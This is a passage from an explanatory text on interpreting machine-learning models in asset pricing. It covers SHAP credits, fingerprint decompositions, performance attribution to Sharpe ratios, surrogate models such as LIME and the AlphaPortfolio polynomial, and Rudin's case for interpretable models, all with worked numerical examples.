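φ(a) = sum over all S without a of: [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ F(S and a) − F(S) ]

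where |S| is the number of inputs in S. The second bracket is the change from fixing a after the inputs in S, and the first is the share of all orders in which exactly those inputs come before a.

*Model Fingerprint* (Li, Li and Turkington, 2026) lists four properties, and this is the only rule that has all of them. The credits add up to the whole amount (efficiency). Two inputs that always contribute the same amount get the same credit (symmetry). An input that never changes anything gets zero (dummy). When two games are added together, each input's credit is the sum of its credits in the two games (additivity).

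Additivity is useful in finance because a forecast is often the average of ten networks' forecasts. Each input's credit for the average forecast is the average of its credits across the ten networks, which removes one difficulty in interpreting such models. Symmetry forces the equal split of the interaction. That split is a convention about fairness, and no data could show that half of the interaction belongs to momentum.

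The convention affects what a manager can tell a client. A stock with high momentum but low volatility has a forecast of only 0.1%, and SHAP gives its momentum a credit of 0.1 and its volatility −0.5. The same momentum score therefore gets a credit of 0.7 in the first stock and 0.1 in this one. If the manager says the fund owns the first stock "for its momentum", the client may reasonably expect high momentum to raise the model's forecast for any stock, but it does so only for volatile stocks.

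The formula also takes a lot of computation. The 94 characteristics in the benchmark study have about 2 × 10²⁸ subsets, so in practice researchers average over a random sample of orders or use shortcuts designed for particular kinds of model, such as decision trees. The example is easy partly because its scores are independent. When inputs are correlated, researchers have to choose how to fill in the missing ones, and the choice can change the credits.

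### Separating interactions from single effects

*Model Fingerprint* is the second paper on a method that Li, Turkington and Yazdani developed at State Street and presented in *Beyond the Black Box* (2020). They wanted to keep interactions between inputs visible. For each input, they compute the average forecast at every value of that input while the others vary as they do in the data, then fit a straight line to the resulting curve. The linear effect is the average absolute distance of the line from its own mean, and the nonlinear effect is the average absolute distance between the curve and the line. For each pair of inputs, the interaction effect is the average absolute size of their joint effect beyond the sum of their separate effects. All three effects are in units of forecast return, so a manager can compare them across models.

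In the small model, momentum has a linear effect of 0.4, volatility has one of 0.2, and their interaction has an effect of 0.6. Here is what each method reports about the same equation:

| Measure | Momentum | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in squared error, score set to zero | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Rise in squared error, score shuffled | 1.04 | 0.80 |
| Average absolute gradient | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Average absolute SHAP credit | 0.4 | 0.3 |
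| Fingerprint, linear effect | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Fingerprint, interaction | 0.6 (for the pair) | 0.6 (for the pair) |

The interaction is the largest part of this model, but only the fingerprint shows it. The usual chart of average absolute SHAP credits has two bars of similar height and doesn't show that the inputs work together. Li and colleagues compare this to describing a film by how important each character is, without explaining the plot.

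In 2026, Li and colleagues proved that the two methods are consistent. An input's SHAP credit equals its own effect plus half of every pairwise interaction it belongs to, a third of every three-way interaction, and so on. With 94 characteristics, a single credit can include parts of 93 pairwise effects and 4,278 three-way ones. Computing only the single and pairwise effects takes far less time, and the rest can be combined into one term. In a house-price model with eight inputs, the low-order effects covered about 97% of the prediction. Return models may need more of the higher-order terms.

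The 2020 study applied the fingerprint to currencies. Li and colleagues trained a random forest, a set of boosted trees and a neural network to forecast monthly returns on every pair among ten major currencies, using data from 1990 to 2015 and five inputs. In all three models, the strongest interaction was between the difference in interest rates and a measure of market turbulence. In calm markets the models favoured currencies with higher interest rates, which is the carry trade, and in very turbulent markets they favoured those with lower rates.

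An investment committee could discuss that finding in a few minutes. Earlier research had already found that the carry trade behaves differently in turbulent periods, and Li and colleagues had chosen turbulence as an input partly for that reason. But the finding still shows that three quite different algorithms learned a pattern that economists recognise.

Li and colleagues also split the models' investment returns by building portfolios from the linear effects alone, then adding pairwise interactions, then curves, and finally using the full forecast. They put interactions before curves because an interaction can turn a purchase into a short sale, whereas a curve mostly changes the size of a position. In 2002 the pairwise interactions alone would have caused a large loss in all three models, but the higher-order terms cancelled it. These results come from the training data, and adding the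 effects in a different order would give different figures.

### Forecasts, models and profits

Input credits can explain a single forecast, such as the 1.7% above, or the whole model. An explanation of the whole model usually averages the absolute credits over many stocks and months to show what the model relies on. Neither kind of explanation shows whether an input improved the forecasts, since a model can rely heavily on an input that makes them worse.

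*The Anatomy of Out-of-Sample Forecasting Accuracy* (Borup, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, 2022) develops separate measures of what drives the forecasts and what drives their accuracy. The second, the performance-based Shapley value, uses the same formula but replaces the average forecast F(S) with the forecast error on new data.

If the stock with the 1.7% forecast then loses 1%, its squared error is 7.29. With neither score fixed, the forecast would have been 0.5% and the squared error 2.25. Fixing momentum alone would have given a squared error of 3.61, and fixing volatility alone 2.89. Averaging over the two orders attributes 2.88 of the extra error to momentum and 2.16 to volatility, which add up to the full increase of 5.04. One stock in one month means very little, but the same calculation over thousands of forecasts shows which inputs raised the error and which lowered it.

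Investors care about profits more than squared errors. *The Anatomy of Machine Learning-Based Portfolio Performance* (Goulet Coulombe, Rapach and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies the formula to the Sharpe ratio of a whole strategy. For each subset of inputs, it recomputes all the forecasts, rebuilds each month's portfolio and measures the resulting Sharpe ratio. With no inputs, the investor holds the market.

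The test used boosted decision trees with 207 characteristics of US companies, retrained every month on the previous 13 years of data. The portfolio bought stocks in the top fifth of predicted returns for the next month and sold short those in the bottom fifth, leaving out the smallest companies. The characteristics were put into 20 groups to keep the computation manageable.

| Contribution to annual Sharpe ratio | 1973–2021 | 1973–2002 | 2003–2021 |
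|---|---|---|---|
| Market portfolio (starting point) | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Risk (volatility, market beta, skewness) | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Earnings | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Seasonal momentum (returns in the same month of earlier years) | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Momentum | 0.15 | 0.27 | −0.08 |
| Investment | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Other 15 groups together | 0.37 | 0.63 | −0.06 |
| Model's portfolio | 1.80 | 2.38 | 0.95 |

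The risk and momentum groups produced much of the early success but almost none of the later success. Over the full period, momentum added nearly as much to the average return as risk did (4.5 percentage points a year against 4.8), but it raised volatility by 2.3 points, so it contributed much less to the Sharpe ratio. A chart of SHAP credits for the forecasts would not have shown the difference in Sharpe ratio contributions.

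The later figures are noisy, because a Sharpe ratio measured over 19 years has a standard error of roughly 0.25. Individual contributions may be more precise than that, but a difference of 0.05 between two groups is still weak evidence that one contributes more than the other. The fall in the risk group's contribution, from 0.60 to 0.04, is less likely to be noise. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues also tried switching groups off one at a time, which takes less computation, and found that it often gave quite different contributions.

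### What the rankings have found

Gu and colleagues found that largely the same characteristics mattered across their models. Measures of recent price trends mattered most, including last month's return, momentum and the highest recent daily return. Liquidity measures (company size, trading volume, bid-ask spread) came next, followed by volatility, while valuation ratios and accounting figures ranked lower. The trees and networks used a wider range of characteristics than the linear models, which relied more on past returns.

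Chen, Pelger and Zhu also found that past returns and trading frictions ranked highest. When they varied one characteristic and held the others fixed, the portfolio weight changed almost linearly, but when they varied two or three together, the relationship was complicated. In the fingerprint's terms, their network has large linear effects, small nonlinear effects and large interactions. This fits the benchmark study's evidence on interactions. It also means that a ranking of single characteristics mainly describes the part of the network that a linear model could have reproduced.

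Later work has mostly used SHAP. *Significance of predictors* (2026) re-examined 166 characteristics from earlier research and again found that momentum and trading-based measures had the most predictive power. Liu and Yang (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment*, trained a system to set portfolio weights directly from a few factors extracted by an autoencoder, and used SHAP to credit those factors. They call the result economically intuitive, but the credit given to a factor is hard to interpret if the factor itself is hard to interpret. Bianchi cites his own work with two co-authors on portfolios that account for trading costs. SHAP credits showed that these portfolios relied less on characteristics that require frequent trading, as they should.

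Demirbaga and Xu (2024), in *Empirical Asset Pricing Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, applied SHAP to four kinds of model with 209 characteristics. For boosted trees, the most important characteristics were the highest recent return, closeness to the 52-week high and 12-month momentum, in line with the other studies. However, they report an out-of-sample R² of 76% for that model, compared with 0.40% for the best network in the benchmark study. By the Campbell–Thompson formula, an R² of 76% would give an annual Sharpe ratio above 6 on a single stock, but their best portfolio reached only 1.67. The most likely explanation is that information from the test data leaked into training, in which case the SHAP ranking partly reflects the leak.

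Demirbaga and Xu's neural network had an R² of −0.474, so its forecasts were useless. SHAP still produced an orderly ranking of its inputs, led by short interest, revenue growth, company age and brand capital. Demirbaga and Xu put more trust in the rankings from the models that forecast better. The credits would have summed correctly for every model, because they depend only on how the model produces its forecasts, not on whether those forecasts are accurate.

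Evidence from outside the United States is similar. *Interpretable Factor Decomposition for Decision Intelligence in Large-Scale Financial Markets* (Han, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained boosted trees on 13 characteristics of Chinese stocks. Turnover and company size received the most credit, about 16% of the total each, followed by 12-month momentum with 11%. Four valuation ratios together received 10.7%, and retraining the model without them made it very slightly more accurate.

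Han and colleagues ranked seven groups of inputs by SHAP, then ranked them again by deleting each group and retraining the model. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.54, which could easily be chance with seven groups. Turnover ranked first by SHAP but third by deletion, probably because momentum and volatility can partly replace it. Size ranked first by deletion, so nothing else in the data seems able to replace it.

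| Study | Data | Measure | Leading inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | US, 1957–2016, 94 characteristics | Loss of R², gradients | Price trends, liquidity, volatility |
| Chen, Pelger and Zhu | US, 1967–2016, 46 characteristics | Gradients | Past returns, trading frictions |
| Demirbaga and Xu | US, 1957–2022, 209 characteristics | SHAP | Highest recent return, 52-week high, momentum |
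| Goulet Coulombe and colleagues | US, 1973–2021, 207 characteristics | Contribution to Sharpe ratio | Risk, earnings, seasonal momentum, momentum |
| Han and colleagues | China, 2009–2019, 13 characteristics | SHAP | Turnover, size, momentum |
| *Significance of predictors* | 166 characteristics | SHAP | Momentum, trading-based measures |

Prices and trading rank above valuation ratios in all the rankings for forecasts one month ahead. The six rows are only partly independent evidence, because most of the studies use the same US stock returns and overlapping lists of characteristics. The short horizon probably also favours signals that change quickly, so an investor who holds stocks for three years can't conclude from these rankings that valuation is unimportant.

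Jo and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking Variable Importance in Machine Learning*, found that the smallest stocks dominate conventional models and inflate their returns. They also found that importance measured on the training data is a poor guide to which characteristics add value on new data, and that some characteristics consistently reduce performance. Liquidity and risk signals mattered most in their out-of-sample tests.

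Short-term reversal, the tendency of last month's losers to recover, shows how much the measure can matter. It ranks near the top in both the benchmark study and the work of Chen, Pelger and Zhu. In the portfolio that Goulet Coulombe and colleagues built without the smallest companies, the reversal group lowered the Sharpe ratio by 0.03 over the full period and by 0.13 after 2002, the worst contribution of any group. The models also differ, so the measure may not explain the whole difference. But a manager who saw only the first kind of ranking could easily believe reversal was earning the fund money.

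### What a portfolio manager can do with the credits

The simplest use, as in Bianchi's talk, is to answer a question about a single position. The manager can also add credits across positions, using the portfolio weights, because a portfolio's forecast is the weighted sum of its stocks' forecasts. If the long and short positions are equal in size, the average forecast cancels out, and the summed credits fully account for the return the model expects from the portfolio. A risk manager could use them to notice that a fund with 500 positions is mostly a single bet on momentum.

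These totals can be mistaken for the fund's exposures. Suppose the fund buys the stock with both scores at +1 and sells short one with low momentum and the same high volatility score, whose forecast is −0.3%. The expected gain is 2.0 percentage points, of which SHAP credits 1.4 to momentum and 0.6 to volatility. But the fund has made no bet on volatility, because the two stocks have the same volatility score. The 0.6 arises only because momentum matters more in volatile stocks, and SHAP gives volatility half the credit for that interaction. A manager who reported the 0.6 as exposure to volatility would be wrong, and a fingerprint of the same position would prevent the mistake.

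After a bad year, the manager can use performance attribution to separate inputs that the model relied on from inputs that lost money. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues also split contributions between purchases and short sales, and found that the risk group's contribution to returns beyond standard factors came mainly from short sales. Some stocks are expensive or impossible to borrow, and a fund that cannot sell short would miss much of the benefit.

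These methods give a manager more information than the forecast alone, but not the hypothesis that Lueck asked for. A credit of 0.7 for momentum shows that momentum moved the forecast, but the manager still needs a separate argument for why high-momentum stocks should keep rising.

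## Explaining a finished model by fitting a simpler one to it

A manager can also explain a network by training a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate it. If the surrogate imitates the network closely, the manager can read the surrogate instead. The manager can also use it to estimate what the network would forecast for the same stock with, say, higher momentum, whereas input credits only divide up a forecast the network has already made. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, list surrogates among the common ways to explain models that people cannot read directly, and warn that all such explanations can mislead.

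### Training and checking a surrogate

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the trained network on many stocks and months, and record its forecasts.
2. Fit a readable model to those forecasts, such as a small decision tree, a list of if-then rules or a linear equation. Actual returns play no part in this step.
3. Compare the two models' forecasts on stocks and months left out of step 2.
4. Read the tree, the rules or the coefficients as a description of the network.

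The comparison in step 3 measures fidelity, usually as an R²:

fidelity = 1 − (sum of squared gaps between the two models' forecasts) / (sum of squared gaps between the network's forecasts and their average)

A fidelity of 1 means that the surrogate imitates the network perfectly, and 0 means that it does no better than repeating the network's average forecast. The formula doesn't use returns. A surrogate can have a fidelity of 0.95 to a network that explains only 0.4% of the variation in monthly returns, because the network's forecasts contain none of the noise in the returns.

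Take the small model from the previous section, in which momentum m and volatility v are each +1 or −1:

forecast = 0.5 + 0.4m + 0.2v + 0.6mv

Here are four possible surrogates for it:

| Surrogate | What the manager reads | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with one split, on momentum | 0.9 if momentum is high, 0.1 if low | 29% |
| Linear equation | 0.5 + 0.4m + 0.2v | 36% |
| Tree with two levels of splits | Four forecasts: 1.7, 0.1, −0.3 and 0.5 | 100% |
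| One split on volatility, then a line in each half | 0.7 + 1.0m if volatility is high, 0.3 − 0.2m if low | 100% |

The last one is the easiest to explain to a client, since it means that momentum helps a lot among volatile stocks and slightly hurts among calm ones. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compared four algorithms that build such surrogates by splitting the data into regions and fitting a simple equation in each. It judged the results on fidelity, the number of regions (fewer are easier to read) and whether slightly different data produced the same regions.

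When the network is large, making the simpler model readable conflicts with making it imitate the network closely. A decision tree with ten levels can have 1,024 end points, and a committee is no more likely to read it than to read the network. A smaller tree is readable but may imitate the network badly.

### Imitating the network near one stock

All four surrogates above are global, meaning that they imitate the network for every stock. A local surrogate imitates it only in the neighbourhood of one stock, where a simple equation has a better chance of fitting. The best-known method is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016. It works as follows:

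1. Choose the stock whose forecast needs explaining.
2. Generate several thousand imaginary stocks by drawing characteristics at random, for example from the distribution in the training data.
3. Ask the network for a forecast for each one.
4. Give each imaginary stock a weight that falls with its distance from the real one.
5. Fit a linear equation to the weighted forecasts and read its coefficients.

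A common weight is exp(−d²/s²), where d is the distance and s is a width the analyst chooses. With s = 0.5, an imaginary stock at a distance of 0.25 gets a weight of 0.78, and one at a distance of 1 gets 0.02.

Suppose the scores in the small model can also take values between −1 and +1. For a stock with both scores at +1, a narrow neighbourhood gives coefficients close to 1.0 for momentum and 0.8 for volatility. These are the gradients at that point, but LIME estimates them from forecasts alone, so it also works on models that have no gradients, such as decision trees. With a very wide neighbourhood, the coefficients fall to 0.4 and 0.2, the same as in the global linear surrogate. The manager could therefore report quite different effects of momentum on the same forecast depending on the neighbourhood's width. Herbinger and colleagues call this instability a major drawback of LIME.

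### Finding what changes the effect of momentum

*Interpreting Cross-Section Returns of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses differences in LIME coefficients across stocks to study how characteristics interact. A LIME coefficient for momentum measures how strongly momentum moves the forecast for one stock. If the coefficient differs from stock to stock, some other characteristic must be changing momentum's effect.

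They first sorted stocks into groups by the LIME coefficient of one characteristic. Within each group, they sorted stocks by the characteristic itself and measured the return from buying the top stocks and shorting the bottom ones. In the small model, the LIME coefficient for momentum is about 1.0 for volatile stocks and −0.2 for calm ones, so the first sort would separate the two. Buying high momentum and shorting low momentum would then earn 2.0 percentage points among volatile stocks and lose 0.4 among calm ones. An investor who skipped the first sort would see only the average, 0.8.

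The real data had the same pattern, with a weak overall result hiding two fairly strong effects of opposite sign. A simple sort on six-month momentum earned 0.36% a month, with a t-statistic of only 1.4. Among stocks with the lowest LIME coefficients it lost 1.03% (t = −3.1), and among those with the highest it earned 1.36% (t = 4.4).

For company size, the simple sort gave a return of −0.73% a month (t = −2.4), while sorting within particular groups gave 3.79% (t = 7), or about 45% a year before compounding. The larger return probably comes from very small stocks that nobody could trade in quantity.

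Li, Lou and colleagues also ran monthly regressions in which the effect of each characteristic could vary with its LIME coefficient, and corrected for the number of characteristics they tested. More characteristics became significant than in ordinary regressions, including trading volume, return volatility and the highest recent daily return.

This use of LIME shows that the effect of momentum depends on something else, but doesn't identify what. In the small example, the manager would still have to compare the two groups and notice that they differ in volatility. The returns are evidence about markets only if the model that LIME explains was trained on other data. Otherwise the sort partly picks out patterns that the model has memorised.

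### A linear surrogate for the transformer

Kelly and colleagues' transformer estimates an SDF portfolio using links between stocks. Its one-line version, w = A X λ, is the most ambitious surrogate in asset pricing.

They tested both on monthly US data from 1963 to 2022, leaving out the tiniest companies. Every month they refitted the models on the previous 60 months and recorded the following month's return, starting in February 1968. They also measured pricing error, which is roughly a model's error on the portfolio it prices worst, out of all those an investor could build from 132 known factors. To help separate the effects, they included two other models, a plain linear one and a deep network in which each stock's weight depends only on its own characteristics.

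| Model | Links between stocks | Hidden layers | Sharpe ratio, 1968–2022 | Pricing error, 1968–2022 | Sharpe ratio after 2002 | Sharpe ratio, largest companies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain linear | No | No | 3.60 | 0.15 | 2.03 | 1.15 |
| Linear transformer (surrogate) | Yes | No | 3.89 | 0.14 | 2.25 | 1.05 |
| Deep network | No | Yes | 4.31 | 0.13 | 3.07 | 1.18 |
| Full transformer | Yes | Yes | 4.57 | 0.09 | 3.37 | 1.84 |

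The very high ratios come largely from small stocks. For the last column, Kelly and colleagues trained and tested the models only on companies above the 80th percentile of size on the New York Stock Exchange.

The surrogate is useful because its algebra can be taken apart, in two ways. The first way treats it as a portfolio of factors. A plain linear model holds each of the 132 characteristic-based factors in a fixed amount until the next refit. Multiplying out the linear transformer gives

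portfolio return = (W S λ)′ F, with S = X′X

where F is the list of factor returns and W S λ is the amount held of each. S is a table of how closely each pair of characteristics lines up across stocks that month, for example whether recent winners also tend to be cheap. S changes from month to month, so the amounts change too. In other words, the model times factors, an activity that an investment committee already knows and can question.

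The second way splits the attention matrix A, which holds the links between stocks, into a symmetric part, (A + A′)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (A − A′)/2. In the symmetric part, any two stocks affect each other equally, and earlier theory showed that strategies based on each stock's own characteristics can fully explain the returns from these links. In the antisymmetric part, the two effects have opposite signs, and own characteristics can't explain the returns. Kelly and colleagues found a Sharpe ratio of 3.23 for the symmetric part and 3.10 for the antisymmetric part, with a correlation of 0.32 between them. The best mix of two such strategies has a Sharpe ratio of about 3.9, which matches the surrogate's 3.89. About half of the surrogate's performance therefore comes from the antisymmetric part, which a model that treats each stock separately can't capture.

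This rather surprising finding is clear for the surrogate but much less clear for the transformer. Kelly and colleagues fitted the linear transformer to returns, not to the full transformer's portfolio weights, so it is a simpler related model and not an imitation in the sense of step 2 above. The two models' returns have a correlation of 0.78. The plain linear model, which has no links between stocks, has a correlation of 0.76 with the full transformer, so adding the links hardly brought the surrogate any closer. Kelly and colleagues write that the linear version "largely fails to unlock any benefits of cross-asset information sharing".

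The surrogate is also least informative for the largest companies, where large investors would most want to use it. Its Sharpe ratio for those stocks is 1.05, slightly below that of the plain linear model, while the full transformer reaches 1.84. The transformer's advantage there depends on having both links and hidden layers, and the surrogate has only the links. Kelly and colleagues leave the symmetric split of the full model to later research.

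The version of the surrogate in the table has about 2.3 million coefficients, more than the full transformer. A manager can read it through the two decompositions but not coefficient by coefficient.

### AlphaPortfolio's polynomial

In *AlphaPortfolio*, Cong, Tang and colleagues (2021) built a surrogate for a trading policy rather than for a return forecast. They trained their network by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, in this case the portfolio's Sharpe ratio over the following 12 months. Each month the network gives every US stock a "winner score". The portfolio buys the tenth of stocks with the highest scores and sells short the tenth with the lowest.

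To explain the scores, Cong and colleagues computed the average absolute gradient of the score with respect to each input and kept the inputs with the largest averages. They then formed squares and products of those inputs. A Lasso regression, which sets the coefficients of weak terms to zero, selected 50 to 60 terms, and an ordinary regression of the scores on these terms gave the polynomial. They repeated this for every month from 1990 to 2016. Finally, they traded on the polynomial's scores to see how much of the original model's performance remained.

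| | All stocks | Without the smallest 10% | Without the smallest 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio, network | 2.00 | 2.31 | 2.21 |
| Sharpe ratio, polynomial | 1.02 | 1.79 | 2.04 |
| Annual return, network | 17.0% | 17.1% | 18.1% |
| Annual return, polynomial | 16.8% | 22.2% | 19.2% |
| Annual volatility, network | 8.5% | 7.4% | 8.2% |
| Annual volatility, polynomial | 16.4% | 12.4% | 9.4% |

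With all stocks included, the polynomial earned almost exactly the network's return but with nearly twice the volatility. So it seems to capture why the network predicts that some stocks will do well, but not how the network limits risk. Among larger companies the two perform similarly, so a manager could reasonably use the polynomial to describe the strategy there.

Cong and colleagues advise against using the polynomial to trade instead of the network. In this test, the polynomial could not have run without the network, because its coefficients were fitted each month to the network's scores for that month. Cong and colleagues also fitted a polynomial to scores from the training period only, applied it to later years, and report similar results.

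The term for inventory growth was among the three most important in 82% of months, the square of pre-tax profit margin in 50%, and Tobin's Q (a company's market value relative to the value of its assets) in 37%. Trading signals tended to be less important when accounting figures were more important (a correlation of −0.33). Price trends ranked highest in the return-forecasting studies of the previous section. The 12-month objective may explain the difference, since inventories change more slowly than prices.

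Products of two inputs mattered little in the polynomial. Cong and colleagues conclude that interactions contribute little to this network's performance, and suggest that they may matter more in models that forecast returns. But 50 to 60 terms may also have been too few to capture interactions spread thinly over hundreds of inputs. The extra volatility among all stocks shows that the polynomial missed something, but doesn't identify what was missing.

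They also regressed the scores on topics in companies' annual and quarterly filings. The network tended to buy companies that wrote about sales, profitability and cutting losses, and to sell short those that wrote about real estate, mistakes and corporate events. A client could easily follow this description, but it covers only which stocks the network chooses, not how it chooses them, because the filings were not among the network's inputs.

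The method can also expose a flaw. When the smallest companies were excluded, a version of AlphaPortfolio with an older type of network reached a Sharpe ratio of about 3, higher than the main version's. But the polynomials showed that it used its inputs erratically from month to month, so Cong and colleagues considered it less suitable. A revised paper, *AlphaPortfolio* (Cong, Tang and Wang, 2026), still uses the polynomial analysis to identify what drives performance.

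### What a close imitation can leave out

AlphaPortfolio's polynomial and the linear transformer both fall visibly short of the originals. A more awkward case arises when the surrogate fits very well. Change the last coefficient of the small model from 0.6 to 0.1:

forecast = 0.5 + 0.4m + 0.2v + 0.1mv

The forecasts now have a variance of 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.21. The linear surrogate, 0.5 + 0.4m + 0.2v, reproduces 0.20 of that 0.21, so its fidelity is about 95%. The missing 5% is the interaction, which is the only part of the forecast that a linear model could not have found. A committee would probably still take 95% fidelity to mean that the surrogate explains almost everything important.

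If the network's equation is correct, a linear regression on actual returns would, with enough data, produce the same surrogate. The manager would then be justifying the network by describing a model that the firm could have had without it.

How much this matters depends on which effects still predict returns. If all three do, an investor who holds stocks in proportion to the surrogate's forecasts gives up only about 2% of the Sharpe ratio. But fidelity weights each part of the forecast by how much it moves the forecast, not by how much it earns. If the separate effects of momentum and volatility had disappeared since the network was trained and only their interaction still predicted returns, a portfolio based on the network would still make some money, while one based on the surrogate would make none. Fidelity would still be 95%. This is a realistic worry because well-known single effects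 attract the most imitators.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a gap of this kind in ordinary data. He trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions, and fitted a second linear model directly to the costs.

| Model | R² on actual insurance costs |
|---|---|
| Network | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted to the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.67 |

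The surrogate's fidelity was 0.92, yet it predicted costs worse than a linear model fitted directly to the costs. A surrogate should not normally do so much worse, because the two linear models coincide if the network's errors are unrelated to the inputs. The network probably made systematic errors that the surrogate reproduced.

In a second test, Eshbaugh trained a network on Californian house prices using only the middle 80% of incomes, then applied it to the richest 10%. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both groups. The surrogate's typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle group, but 0.086 smaller in the richest group. A manager who monitored only fidelity would not have noticed that the surrogate had become more accurate than the network. Both tests used small datasets with far less noise than stock returns, and Eshbaugh tried only linear surrogates, so we can infer little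 about return models from the size of the gaps. However, the mathematics behind the gaps applies to any surrogate.

Supporters of surrogates can reply that a firm can measure the network's gain over its surrogate and report it alongside the fidelity. The firm trades both models on paper and regresses the network's returns on the surrogate's. The part that the regression can't explain is what the network adds. Kelly and colleagues ran this regression for their transformer from 1977 to 2016, with both portfolios scaled to a volatility of 15%. The transformer earned about 2.3% a month that exposure to the linear version could not explain, with a t-statistic of 12.9. (They label the figure as annual, but their Sharpe ratios imply that it is monthly.)

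With those two numbers, a committee might give most of the capital to the surrogate, which it can read, and set a separate limit on the risk taken by the rest. Someone with Lueck's condition could trade the surrogate alone and would know roughly what that choice cost. But the measured gain is still a backtest result, and it doesn't show why the unexplained part made money. The house-price test also shows that the gain can turn into a loss while fidelity stays the same, so the firm would have to keep measuring the gain after it starts using the network.

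## Building the model so that it can be read

When a fund uses a surrogate, the committee reads a different model from the one the fund trades. Some researchers would avoid this by using only models that people can read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for this approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Her examples came mostly from criminal justice and medicine, and none involved forecasting stock returns.

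### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that no explanation of a black box can be completely faithful. An explanation that reproduced every calculation would itself be a readable version of the model, and nobody would need the original. So explanations must sometimes be wrong, and a user who knows that one in ten is wrong can't tell which one.

People usually accept opaque models because they assume that black boxes are more accurate. Rudin calls this trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tabular data whose columns are already meaningful. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, requires more than 130 inputs. In data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS did. When Rudin worked on forecasting electrical failures in New York City, the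 choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team find data errors and false assumptions, and correcting them improved the forecasts significantly.

Rudin also offers a reason readable models should do so well. Data are finite, so many models fit them almost equally well. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set and suspects that the set is often large. A large and varied set probably contains at least one model that people can read, though finding it may take a lot of computing and expert time.

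Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates this as a burden of proof on whoever deploys the black box, and predicts that people would then rarely, if ever, use black boxes for such decisions. Rudin also suggests a weaker rule that would only require firms to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

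### From bail decisions to stock returns

Parts of this argument apply well to return models. These models use tables of meaningful columns, such as size and momentum, and Rudin expects readable models to do best on such data. Noise should also make the Rashomon set larger, because it makes good models harder to tell apart. In the benchmark study by Gu, Kelly and Xiu, the networks' gain in accuracy over penalised linear models was only marginally significant.

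But "equally accurate" is a poor test for return models. In that study, the three-layer network's R² was only a fraction of a percentage point higher than the three-characteristic regression's, yet its Sharpe ratio was about twice as high. A firm that adopted Rudin's rule would have to compare the models' profits, and it can take many years to establish a difference.

The New York experience is also hard to repeat. A researcher who reads a return model, corrects the data and fits the model again to the same history has run another backtest, and Arnott and colleagues would want it counted. Some corrections are plainly right, such as removing a figure that nobody knew at the time, but others only improve the backtest results.

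Rudin's best example of a readable neural network classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with stored examples, such as the head of a sparrow. People can check the comparisons because they know what a sparrow looks like. *Interpretable Machine Learning Modelling for Asset Pricing* (Kapetanios and Kempf, 2022) points out that returns are far noisier than images, so people cannot check in the same way where a return model finds its signal. A large Rashomon set makes this worse, because several readable models may fit equally well but suggest different accounts of the market.

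The stakes also differ, because a fund holds hundreds of positions and can cap each one to limit its loss from a bad prediction, while a defendant gets only one bail decision. But Rudin's complaint that companies profit from black boxes without bearing the consequences of their errors partly applies to a manager who earns fees on other people's money.

Rudin treats interpretability as a matter of degree, ranging from fully transparent models to models whose form is only lightly constrained. Asset-pricing researchers have tried designs across this range.

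### Exposures that are weighted sums

Instrumented principal components, which Kelly, Pruitt and Su introduced in 2019, is one of the more transparent models. Like the autoencoder, it explains a stock's return by its exposure to a few factors estimated from the data. But each exposure is a weighted sum of the stock's characteristics rather than the output of a neural network. With 61 characteristics and five factors, the weights form a table of 305 numbers.

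Suppose there are two factors, with average returns of 0.5% and 0.2% a month, and that a stock's exposures depend on its momentum m and size s:

exposure to factor 1 = 1 + 0.4m

exposure to factor 2 = 0.3m − 0.5s

Multiplying each exposure by the factor's average return and adding up gives

forecast = 0.5 + 0.26m − 0.1s

A manager can read this like an ordinary regression. The model also splits the 0.26 for momentum into 0.20 for exposure to factor 1 and 0.06 for exposure to factor 2.

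That split depends on an arbitrary choice of factors. An analyst could replace the two unnamed factors with two different mixtures of them without changing the fit or any forecast. The total of 0.26 would stay the same, but the 0.20 and 0.06 would change. A more serious limitation is that the forecast contains no interactions between characteristics unless a researcher multiplies them together beforehand.

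### Panel trees

Panel trees allow interactions and still fit on one page. Cong, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Growing the Efficient Frontier on Panel Trees*, divide stocks into ten groups through a series of yes-or-no questions and treat each group as a portfolio:

1. Put all stocks in one portfolio, weighted by market value.
2. Try splitting it on every characteristic, at the 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles. With 61 characteristics, that gives 244 possible splits.
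3. For each one, find the mix of the resulting portfolios with the highest Sharpe ratio, and keep the split that makes this ratio highest.
4. Repeat, considering splits of every existing group, until there are ten.

To limit overfitting, this tree chooses each split based on all the portfolios together, whereas an ordinary decision tree chooses each split to reduce forecast errors within one group. The same splits apply in every month. Step 3 uses the earlier formula for the stochastic discount factor, with a small adjustment for stability. The calculation is manageable because there are at most ten portfolios.

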